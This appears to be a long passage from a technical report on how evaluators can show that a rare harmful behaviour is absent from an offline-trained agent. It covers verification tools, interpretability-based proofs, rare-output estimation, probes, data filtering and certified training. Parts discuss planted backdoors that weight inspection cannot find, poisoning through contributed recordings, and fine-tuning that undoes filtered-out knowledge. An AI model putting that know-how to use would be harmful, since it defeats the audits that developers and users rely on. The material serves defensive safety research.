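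Wider ranges are much harder to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. α,β-CROWN guaranteed the right label for 66% of test images when each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of its full range. For a similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255, it guaranteed the right label for only 35%. It failed to settle 5% of 60,000 such checks within 1,000 seconds each.

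The vision transformers in the table have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced layer normalisation, which the Decision Transformer uses, with a simpler operation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same range of sizes for the previous year's transformers. Another benchmark includes larger networks, some with transformer parts, but these have only five inputs, each confined to a small range. This is mildly encouraging for a steerable agent because a target return is a single number, so with a fixed state and history, a tester would have to cover only one dimension.

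Bugs in the verification software can also produce false proofs. The 2026 results list wrong or unsupported answers for eight of the 13 tools. The counts range from one each for α,β-CROWN and CORA to 955 for an unfinished entry with a late bug. The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so a false proof counts as an error only if another tool finds a valid violation. They hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check.

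Rounding is another problem because many tools assume exact arithmetic, while the running network rounds its numbers. Rounding errors are unlikely to matter if the calculated bound on m is −0.1, but they might if it is −0.0000001.

### From one action to a whole episode

Unlike a claim about an image classifier's single output, an absence claim covers a whole episode, in which each action affects what the agent sees next. One approach is to start with a range of states and calculate the range the agent can reach after each step. CORA and another tool, NNV, can do this for networks that control physical systems, such as a car that has to keep a safe distance. But each calculated range is usually somewhat too wide, and the next step starts from it. If every step makes the range 10% too wide, the range after 50 steps is more than 100 times too wide.

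Another approach avoids following the episode. The tester looks for a set S of states with three properties:

1. Every episode starts in S.
2. No state in S counts as X.
3. From any state in S, the agent's next action leads to another state in S.

If all three hold, the agent stays in S and never does X, however long the episode lasts. The tool has to verify only a single step, but it must do so for every state in S. For the delivery robot, S might contain every position and speed from which it can still stop before the forbidden area.

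The control benchmark in the table requires this kind of proof. It combines the policy, the system's movement and a learned description of the safe set into one network, so that ordinary verification tools can check it. Similarly, in the drone benchmark, the tool proves the controller's stability using a learned quantity that should fall as the drone settles. Both benchmarks need a model of the environment. The drone's movement is modelled by a small network trained to approximate its physics, so the proof applies to the real drone only if the approximation is good enough.

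A Decision Transformer's next action depends on everything in its context window, so S has to contain histories as well as states. If each step takes ten numbers to describe, a window of 20 steps takes 200, compared with at most six in the control benchmark. The proof also has to cover every return-to-go that can arise during an episode. It is unclear whether anyone has verified a return-conditioned transformer over whole episodes.

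A proof can also bound p(c) for an agent that samples its actions. Suppose X requires one particular action, and a tool proves that the network's score for it is always at least k below the highest score. The softmax function then gives that action a probability of at most e⁻ᵏ. With k = 14, this bound is about 0.0000008 per step. Over 1,000 steps, the probability of X is therefore at most about 0.0008, which is below a threshold of 0.001 for every condition the proof covers.

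### Proofs that start from an explanation

General-purpose tools don't use information about how a particular network solves its task. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of the computations inside trained networks, and some researchers have used its explanations to shorten proofs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tries this on small transformers that output the largest of K numbers. A proof without an explanation can run the network on every possible input. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, this takes 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million, and each additional number multiplies the runs by 64. A proof that uses an explanation of how the network picks the largest number can handle many inputs together.

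The method turns an explanation into a program that calculates an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee still holds but is weak. Gross and colleagues found that more detailed explanations led to shorter proofs, and they used the strength of the guarantee to judge how faithful an explanation was. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a general way to grade explanations and lists follow-up work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

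The error rate matters for a claim that a behaviour is absent. If a proof guarantees at least 97% accuracy, the network gives wrong answers to at most 3% of inputs. This is a true upper bound, but only on the average error rate across inputs.

The main obstacle that Gross and colleagues identify is that small errors the explanation does not account for, which they call structureless errors, add up. In the example with the constant −0.3, the explanation is that three ReLUs form a bump 0.2 high, so m is at most −0.1. Suppose the network had 100 more units, each adding or subtracting up to 0.002 in no obvious pattern. Their contributions would mostly cancel, but the proof has to allow for all of them being positive at once, for a total of 0.2. The bound on m then rises to 0.1, and the proof fails even though X almost certainly never occurs.

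The transformers in this work had a single layer, with no layer normalisation and none of the blocks of ReLU-like units that make up much of an ordinary transformer. Even for these simple models, Gross and colleagues could not shorten one part of the proof much. They suggest that future work might estimate the typical size of the leftover terms instead of assuming the worst case, but the result would no longer be a proof.

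### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to estimate the probability of an output that ordinary sampling almost never produces. The paper estimates how often a model that always chooses its most likely next token will produce a particular token when inputs follow a given distribution. A million samples without that token are almost equally likely whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰, so the estimators also use the model's internals.

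One group of methods searches for inputs that produce a given token, then corrects the estimate for having chosen those inputs deliberately. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) explains that these methods can be right on average in theory, but that for the rarest tokens they often find no suitable input and return an estimate of zero, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence that the model never produces the token.

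Another of Wu and Hilton's methods, *quadratic logit decomposition*, avoids most of these zeros. It records the network's internal activity just before the output for each input, and splits each record into the part that favours the target token and the rest. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 1,000 inputs yield a million artificial cases.

This assumes that the two parts are independent. Suppose the token appears only when both parts are extreme, and each is extreme for one input in 1,000. If the parts are independent, the token appears for one input in a million. Otherwise, the true rate could be anywhere from zero, if the extremes never occur together, to one in 1,000, if they always do. According to Parulekar and Liu, the method mainly overestimates how often rare outputs occur in practice.

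Their own method applies the stepwise approach of Eshra and colleagues' black-box method to internal activity instead of prompts. It fits a probability distribution to the recorded activity, then moves samples through a series of levels towards the region where the target token scores highest. The estimate depends on how well the fitted distribution matches the real one.

Parulekar and Liu tested the method on models with one, two and four layers, for tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tended to overestimate. Wu and Hilton had used the true probabilities to adjust their estimates before scoring them.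 A tester cannot do this for an unknown rare behaviour, and Parulekar and Liu designed a score that doesn't require it.

An estimate that tends to be too high can still fall below the true value, so it is not an upper bound. These methods also estimate an average over a chosen distribution of inputs, and they do so for a single output rather than a whole episode. The kinked function is difficult for any method that extrapolates from internal values, because m is exactly −0.1 at all six tested targets and these values contain no sign of the peak at 0.5.

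### Probes for a behaviour nobody has seen

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity and predicts something from it, such as whether the delivery robot is about to take the forbidden route. Barez and colleagues caution researchers about what they conclude from finding information inside a network. If a probe can tell that the forbidden area is near, the network represents where the area is, but this does not show that the robot will enter it.

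Srivastava calculates how many samples it takes to estimate the average harm to users with a probe that detects trigger inputs. The probe's quality γ is its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, so a probe with 0.9 for both has a quality of 0.8. To get within a tolerance e of the true harm, with a probability of failure of at most η, Srivastava's theorem requires

(18 / (γ²e²)) × ln(12/η)

samples from deployment. For a quality of 0.8, a tolerance of 0.05 and a failure rate of 0.05, this is about 62,000, plus the same number of evaluation samples. The number does not depend on how rarely triggers occur in tests, because the tester has access to the inputs that users supply.

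However, the proof mistakenly drops a factor equal to the share of inputs that are triggers. Suppose 20% of inputs are triggers that cause a harm of 1, the rest cause none, and the probe has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. The average harm is 0.2, but Srivastava's formulas approach 0.11 as the tester collects more samples. The calculation for the share of triggers alone is sound and needs only about 1,200 deployment samples for the same tolerance and failure rate. But a tolerance of 0.05 is of little use for a threshold of 0.001. Reducing the tolerance to 0.0005 raises the number of samples to about 11.5 million.

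A tester who can score what the agent does in deployment does not need the probe, because about 740 scored runs are enough to estimate the average harm to within 0.05. A probe is more useful when the tester has a log of users' requests but cannot run the agent on them, or wants a warning before the agent acts.

These numbers are valid only if the tester knows the probe's sensitivity and specificity. Measuring sensitivity requires examples of the behaviour, and a clean sweep provides none. A wrong value for sensitivity can hide the behaviour. Suppose the tester believes that both sensitivity and specificity are 0.9 and is right about specificity, but the probe detects only 10% of cases of a new kind of X. The probe then raises an alarm on 10% of inputs, whether X is present or not. The correction formula subtracts the expected 10% of false alarms and gives an estimate of zero, even if every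 input leads to X.

Testers of offline-trained agents can partly get around this by feeding the network recorded trajectories that contain X and applying the probe to its activity just before X begins. If the probe flags 300 out of 300 such trajectories, the rule of three puts its sensitivity above 99% for trajectories drawn the same way. A tester without such recordings can plant a behaviour in a copy of the agent and check whether the probe detects it.

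As with the detector, a sensitivity measured on known examples may not hold for a new kind of X. If all the recorded cases come from the operator who reverses out of the depot, the probe may have learned to recognise reversing. It could then miss a forbidden route that the agent pieces together from other drivers' trips, or one that appears only at a target outside the data. The tester is therefore assuming a sensitivity for unseen behaviour, and should state that assumption with the result.

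### Behaviours that the weights can hide

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted behaviours are impossible to find efficiently even with full access to the weights.

This result probably matters little for behaviours that an agent learns from ordinary mixed data. Somebody has to design the hidden behaviour, whereas ordinary training adjusts the weights only to predict the recorded actions better. An agent that learns X this way does so because X occurred in the recordings under certain returns or after certain openings, and a tester can look for those returns and openings in the data.

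The result matters more when the tester does not know where the weights came from. A company that trains a robot on its own logs has little reason to suspect a cryptographic trigger, but one that downloads a finished agent has to trust whoever trained it. Training on logs from unknown contributors is an intermediate case. A contributor can add trajectories that link X to an unusual opening, but recordings alone may or may not be able to make X as hard to find as a cryptographic trigger would.

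X can also be hard to rule out when nobody has hidden it. One of the competition's benchmarks rewrites networks so that they compute the same outputs but are harder to verify, so the difficulty depends on the weights as well as the behaviour. Ordinary training could produce weights that are equally hard to verify. If a tool times out, the tester has learned almost nothing about whether the agent does X.

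If a network does X under some condition in C, a verifier without errors will either find X or fail to reach an answer, and will never report that X is absent. A tester who approves only agents with a completed proof that X is absent is therefore protected against planted behaviours, even those with a cryptographic trigger, provided that the proof covers all of C and the model of the environment is accurate. However, the tester will also reject many agents that never do X.

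## Ruling a behaviour out through the training data or the interface

Besides black-box tests and weight-level methods, an evaluator has two options that do not require a proof about the network. The agent learned from a fixed set of recordings, so the evaluator can search them for X. The agent also acts through a program that the developer wrote, and the evaluator can change that program so that X cannot happen.

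### Searching the recordings

An auditor with the recordings can run the detector on all of them, because there are finitely many, and this takes no test runs. If X occurs in one recording out of 10,000, the search can find it, along with that recording's return and opening. A sweep over prompts and target returns finds X only if the tester happens to supply something close to that opening.

The search can be no more reliable than its detector. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.8 misses a single occurrence of X 20% of the time. If X occurs five times and the misses are independent, the detector misses all five with a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. A detector that can't recognise this kind of X will miss it however often it occurs.

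The auditor should search short stretches as well as whole episodes, because a Decision Transformer trains on short stretches, and a few seconds of X can occur within an otherwise ordinary shift. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports a similar problem in language models, which can learn a capability from short runs of tokens within documents. A filter that deletes whole documents has to remove a lot of harmless text to catch these runs.

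Deleting nearly all the recordings of X may not rule it out. In the delivery robot's data, 100 of 10,000 trajectories show the forbidden route. Of these, 90 have a return of 40, as do only 10 ordinary trajectories. Suppose a filter deletes 95 of the 100, and the five it misses all have a return of 40. X falls from 1% of the data to about 0.05%, but at a target of 40 an ideal agent still takes the forbidden route in 5 of 15 runs, or 33%. If the filter catches all 100, the predicted rate at 40 is zero, but that prediction rests on the ten remaining recordings with that return, and a trained network may have learned little from them.

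Finding X in the data does not prove that the agent does X, either. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) examines how a language model with 11.5 million parameters keeps or loses a rule about pronouns during training. It concludes that, if the findings generalise, changing the mix of training text can make a model lose a rare rule even when every example of the rule stays in the data. A capability that appears midway through training can be missing at the end. After finding X in the recordings, the tester should run the finished agent under the same returns and openings.

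### Behaviour that no recording contains

An agent can do things that appear in none of its recordings. The clearest example is the shortest-path experiment by Chen and colleagues, who generated 1,000 random walks of ten steps each on a graph with 20 nodes. The reward was 0 at the goal node and −1 at every other node, so the return-to-go was minus the number of steps still needed. None of the walks came from a policy designed to reach the goal.

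In this experiment the model predicted returns-to-go as well as actions, which let it choose its own target at each step. To favour short paths, Chen and colleagues multiplied the probability that the model assigned to each path length k by (11 − k)¹⁰. This factor is 9¹⁰ for a two-step path and 3¹⁰ for an eight-step path, a ratio of 59,049 to 1, so the two-step path scores higher even if the model considers it thousands of times less likely.

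The resulting paths were nearly as short as possible. Many were segments of recorded random walks, but 15.8% were in no recording. The model had joined these from pieces of longer walks, so an auditor who searched the recordings for one of them would not have found it. The 15.8% does not show how often other agents do this, because the weighting is not part of an ordinary Decision Transformer and Chen and colleagues did not use it in their other experiments.

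An agent can also combine pieces without any push towards high returns. Suppose X is carrying chemicals through the canteen. In 100 recorded trips, the robot collects chemicals from the laboratory and turns left at a junction, away from the canteen. In another 900 it carries parcels, and in 300 of these it turns right, through the canteen. X never occurs in these trips. Suppose also that the robot's state doesn't include its load, its context window covers 20 steps, and the laboratory is 30 steps before the junction. If everything else in the window looks the same on all trips, an ideal agent turns right 30% of the time, even when it is carrying chemicals.

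The auditor can look for such combinations by drawing a graph with a point for each recorded context window and an arrow for each recorded step from one window to the next. Every route that an ideal agent can piece together is a path through this graph. In the example, the graph contains the path from the laboratory to the canteen, although no single trip follows it. The windows do not include the load, so the auditor has to track it along each path.

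This search is much better than going through the recordings one by one, but it can't establish that a real network lacks the behaviour. Measured positions and speeds almost never repeat exactly, so the auditor has to decide which windows are similar enough to merge. The network may also take an action that nobody recorded in that situation, and the recordings don't determine what it does at a target without return coverage. An empty search therefore supports the claim that the behaviour is absent only with a further assumption about how the network generalises.

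### How well filtering works in language models

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on how long a gap in the data lasts. In *Deep Ignorance*, they trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on biological threats. Their stronger filter deleted every document that contained two or more terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. They deliberately erred towards removing too much.

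The filtered models did no better than chance on questions where they had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their general knowledge did not suffer noticeably. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtered models resisted this, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer usually undo safeguards that developers add after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid one of the safeguards added after training.

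This is good evidence that the knowledge was absent from the filtered models rather than merely suppressed, but O'Brien and colleagues say that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on the worst case. Their fine-tuning used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that fine-tuning brought filtered models back to the unfiltered level with less than 0.2% of the training tokens, a share that fell as models grew. For a model trained on 550 billion tokens, 0.2% would be 1.1 billion, between three and four times what O'Brien and colleagues tried. The results are compatible, and the resistance may end somewhere beyond 10,000 steps.

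The same 2026 paper finds that withholding data delays a capability by a predictable amount, because what the model learns from the remaining data partly makes up for what is missing. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as the models improve, but filtered models also need less training to acquire the capability once the data are restored. A filter's success on one model is therefore weak evidence about how easily someone could undo the same filter on a stronger one.

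O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer. In the same way, a demonstration in a Prompt-DT prompt can supply a route missing from a robot's training data. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for tendencies. Models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into toxic output than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because toxicity requires no special knowledge.

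Driving through a forbidden area takes no special knowledge, so an agent can still learn the necessary skills from the remaining trips after the forbidden ones are deleted. Filtering is stronger evidence that the agent lacks a behaviour when only the deleted recordings teach the skill that behaviour needs.

### Training that limits the influence of a few recordings

Searching and filtering both depend on recognising X, but *certified training* works without it. It guarantees a limit on how much any small group of trajectories can affect the agent, whatever they contain. Researchers developed it to defend against poisoning, in which an attacker inserts or alters training data, but the guarantee also holds for trajectories that are bad by accident.

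The simplest method, by Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, works by voting:

1. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory to one of, say, 50 groups. The assignment depends only on that trajectory.
2. The developer trains a separate policy on each group.
3. At each step, all 50 policies vote on the action, and the agent takes the action with the most votes.

Adding or removing one trajectory changes one group and therefore at most one vote. With k such changes, the leading action can lose at most k votes and the runner-up can gain at most k, so the chosen action stays the same if the lead is larger than 2k. If the vote is 45 to 5, the lead is 40, and the chosen action stays the same under up to 19 changes.

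Suppose that X occurs in ten of the recordings and nobody knows which ones. Removing them would count as ten changes. At any step where the certificate allows ten or more changes, the agent does what it would have done if it had never seen X. If this is true at every step of an episode, the ten recordings had no effect on that episode. The certificate is useful for recordings that a search has missed, since an auditor who knew which ten they were could delete them and retrain.

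The certificate does not rule out X altogether, because an agent trained without the ten recordings might still do X by combining pieces of others, as in the canteen example. It also applies only to the inputs at which someone has counted the votes. For a return-conditioned agent, those inputs include the return-to-go and the history, so a certificate from a run at a target of 90 does not cover a run at 40. The auditor also needs a limit on how many recordings contain X. In one of the datasets that Wu and colleagues used, with 121,892 trajectories, finding no X in a random sample of 3,000 would still allow about 122 occurrences by the rule of three. Lowering that limit to 17 would take a sample of about 21,500, again with no X found.

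Wu and colleagues also calculate which actions could win after k changes, so a tester who cares only about X can sometimes get a stronger guarantee from the same votes. Suppose the votes are 24 for left, 22 for straight on and 4 for right, and only a right turn leads to the forbidden area. A single change can produce a tie between left and straight on, so the agent's action isn't certain. But even after 12 changes, right has at most 16 votes, while left and straight on share at least 34, so at least one of them has 17 or more. It therefore takes at least 13 changes to make the agent turn right.

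### What a noisy training process adds

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, limit the influence of each trajectory by adding random noise during training. The technique comes from differential privacy, which protects the individuals in a dataset. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in at most k trajectories, and let S be any set of possible trained agents. The guarantee is

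Pr(training on D gives an agent in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(training on D′ gives an agent in S) + δ

where ε and δ are small if there is a lot of noise and k is small.

S can be the set of all agents that violate the absence claim under at least one condition in C. If ε = 1, δ = 0.001, and training without the recordings of X would produce such an agent 1% of the time, then training with them does so at most 2.72 × 1% + 0.1%, or about 2.8%, of the time. Unlike a count of votes at particular steps, this bound covers every condition in C at once. But someone still has to justify the 1%, which is itself a claim about how agents trained on the cleaned data behave under every condition. The probability also describes the training process, so the particular agent it produces may still violate the absence claim.

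To certify single actions, Liu and colleagues train 50 noisy copies of the agent and let them vote. The table shows their results for DQN on two Atari games, including their own run of the COPA method. The last column shows how many trajectories could be changed without changing the agent's action, averaged over the steps of an episode.

| Game | Training | Average score | Average k |
|---|---|---|---|
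| Freeway | Without noise | 20.1 | none |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Freeway | Least noise | 16.9 | 32.6 |
| Freeway | Most noise | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Breakout | Without noise | 385.4 | none |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout | Least noise | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Breakout | Most noise | 268.4 | 16.9 |

The datasets contained 976 trajectories for Freeway and 3,648 for Breakout, so the largest averages are about 10% and 0.5% of the data. Wu and colleagues used far larger datasets and 50 groups in their own experiments, and report averages of about 17 for Freeway, 2 for Breakout and 5 to 8 for a driving simulator. Fifty votes can certify at most 25 changes, even when they are unanimous. Wu and colleagues' highest values are about 0.02% of the trajectories in Freeway and 0.01% in Breakout.

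An average over steps can also hide the steps that matter. In Freeway, the agent mostly moves forward, which nearly any training data will teach it. Wu and colleagues describe bottleneck states in Breakout, such as when the ball approaches the paddle, where votes are close and a wrong move has serious consequences. The delivery robot likewise needs a certificate that holds at the junction, regardless of the average over the corridor.

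If 100 of the 10,000 recordings were forbidden, the voting method would need a lead of more than 200 votes at the junction. That would require at least 201 policies, each trained on about 50 trajectories, which might be too few to learn to drive. If only ten recordings showed X, 50 policies trained on 200 trajectories each could be enough. Certified training therefore suits behaviours that are very rare in the data, which are also the ones a search is most likely to miss.

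Both methods can also guarantee a minimum return. Liu and colleagues report that the return stays above half its normal level with up to 7.17% of the Freeway trajectories changed, against 0.008% for COPA. These percentages exaggerate the improvement, which is from about 10 trajectories to 70. COPA's figure must refer to its own, much larger dataset, because 0.008% of the 976 trajectories Liu and colleagues used is less than a tenth of one trajectory. A guaranteed return still doesn't rule out X, because the robot can earn 90 points by the forbidden route.

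Both papers used agents that learn to estimate returns, and neither tested a return-conditioned one. The voting argument doesn't depend on how the separate policies learn, so it should also apply to a Decision Transformer with discrete actions, but the values of k might be quite different. At a rare target such as 40, many of the separate policies would have few or no recordings to learn from, and they could vote for different actions.

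### Fixing the target and the prompts

A developer can also leave the agent as it is and restrict what users can ask of it. If the program always enters a target of 90 and accepts only five listed prompts, C shrinks from an infinite set to five conditions, and the evaluator can test all five. The evaluator does not need to test what the robot does at a target of 40, because no user can request it.

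The target and the prompt are only part of the network's input. A Decision Transformer's window also contains later returns-to-go, states and actions, which all depend on what happens in the episode. Even with a fixed target, a robot that earns reward too slowly can reach a return-to-go that no recording contains at that stage of the episode.

States and actions can steer the agent too. In the version of the delivery example with the operator who reverses out of the depot, starting that way raises the rate of X at a target of 90 from 0.2% to 17%. If a van parked in front of the depot forces the robot to reverse out, the rate rises by this much even though nobody has changed the target or entered a prompt. Someone could also cause this deliberately by parking a van there.

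The tester therefore has to specify in the claim which starting states and events the robot can meet, and sample or restrict those too. For example, the program could stop the robot whenever its return-to-go or recent movements fall outside the tested range. This makes the robot less useful, since it will sometimes stop when nothing is wrong.

### Removing actions

The strongest restriction is to remove an action. If an agent chooses among discrete actions, the program can set an action's probability to zero before the agent samples. If the program works as intended, the agent never takes that action, whatever the condition or the weights. For an agent that samples its actions, this is the only case in which the threshold t can be exactly zero.

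Removing one action makes the others more likely. Suppose the network gives a forbidden turn a probability of 60% and another harmful action 2%. Once the turn is removed, the program divides the remaining probabilities by 0.4, and the harmful action rises to 5%. The robot may also get into situations that no recording contains, such as standing still at a junction where every recorded driver turned right. A tester should repeat the sweep with the restriction in place, because the earlier results are for a different system.

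The guarantee covers the action but not necessarily the outcome. A robot that cannot turn right can turn left three times and end up facing the same way. With three permitted actions, there are 59,049 possible sequences of ten steps, and any of them might lead into the forbidden area. X may also consist entirely of steps that are harmless on their own. Picking up chemicals and driving through the canteen are both permitted, and removing either would prevent useful work as well as X.

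It is better to place the restriction at the last step that every version of X shares. The robot has to cross the forbidden area's boundary to enter it, so the program can check the robot's position at each step and brake before the boundary. A locked door can also keep the robot out, without software. In the chemicals example, the program has to keep track of whether the robot is carrying chemicals and block the canteen only while it is.

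Such a guard forces the robot to stay within a set of safe states, while verification tries to prove that the network will keep it there unaided. The guard can be built without knowing the network's weights, but it requires a correct model of the robot. A robot moving at 2 metres per second that can slow down by 1 metre per second every second needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop, so a guard that brakes 2.5 metres before the boundary stops it in time. On a wet floor where the brakes are half as effective, the robot needs 4 metres and ends up 1.5 metres inside the forbidden area.

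A guard also has to recognise X while it is happening, or just before. This is easy when X is crossing a boundary on a floor plan, but hard when X is something like reckless driving, where there may be no single step to block. The claim that X has been ruled out then applies only to the network and the program together. If another company runs the same weights without the guard, or an update lets users choose the target again, the evaluator has to start again from the original set of conditions.
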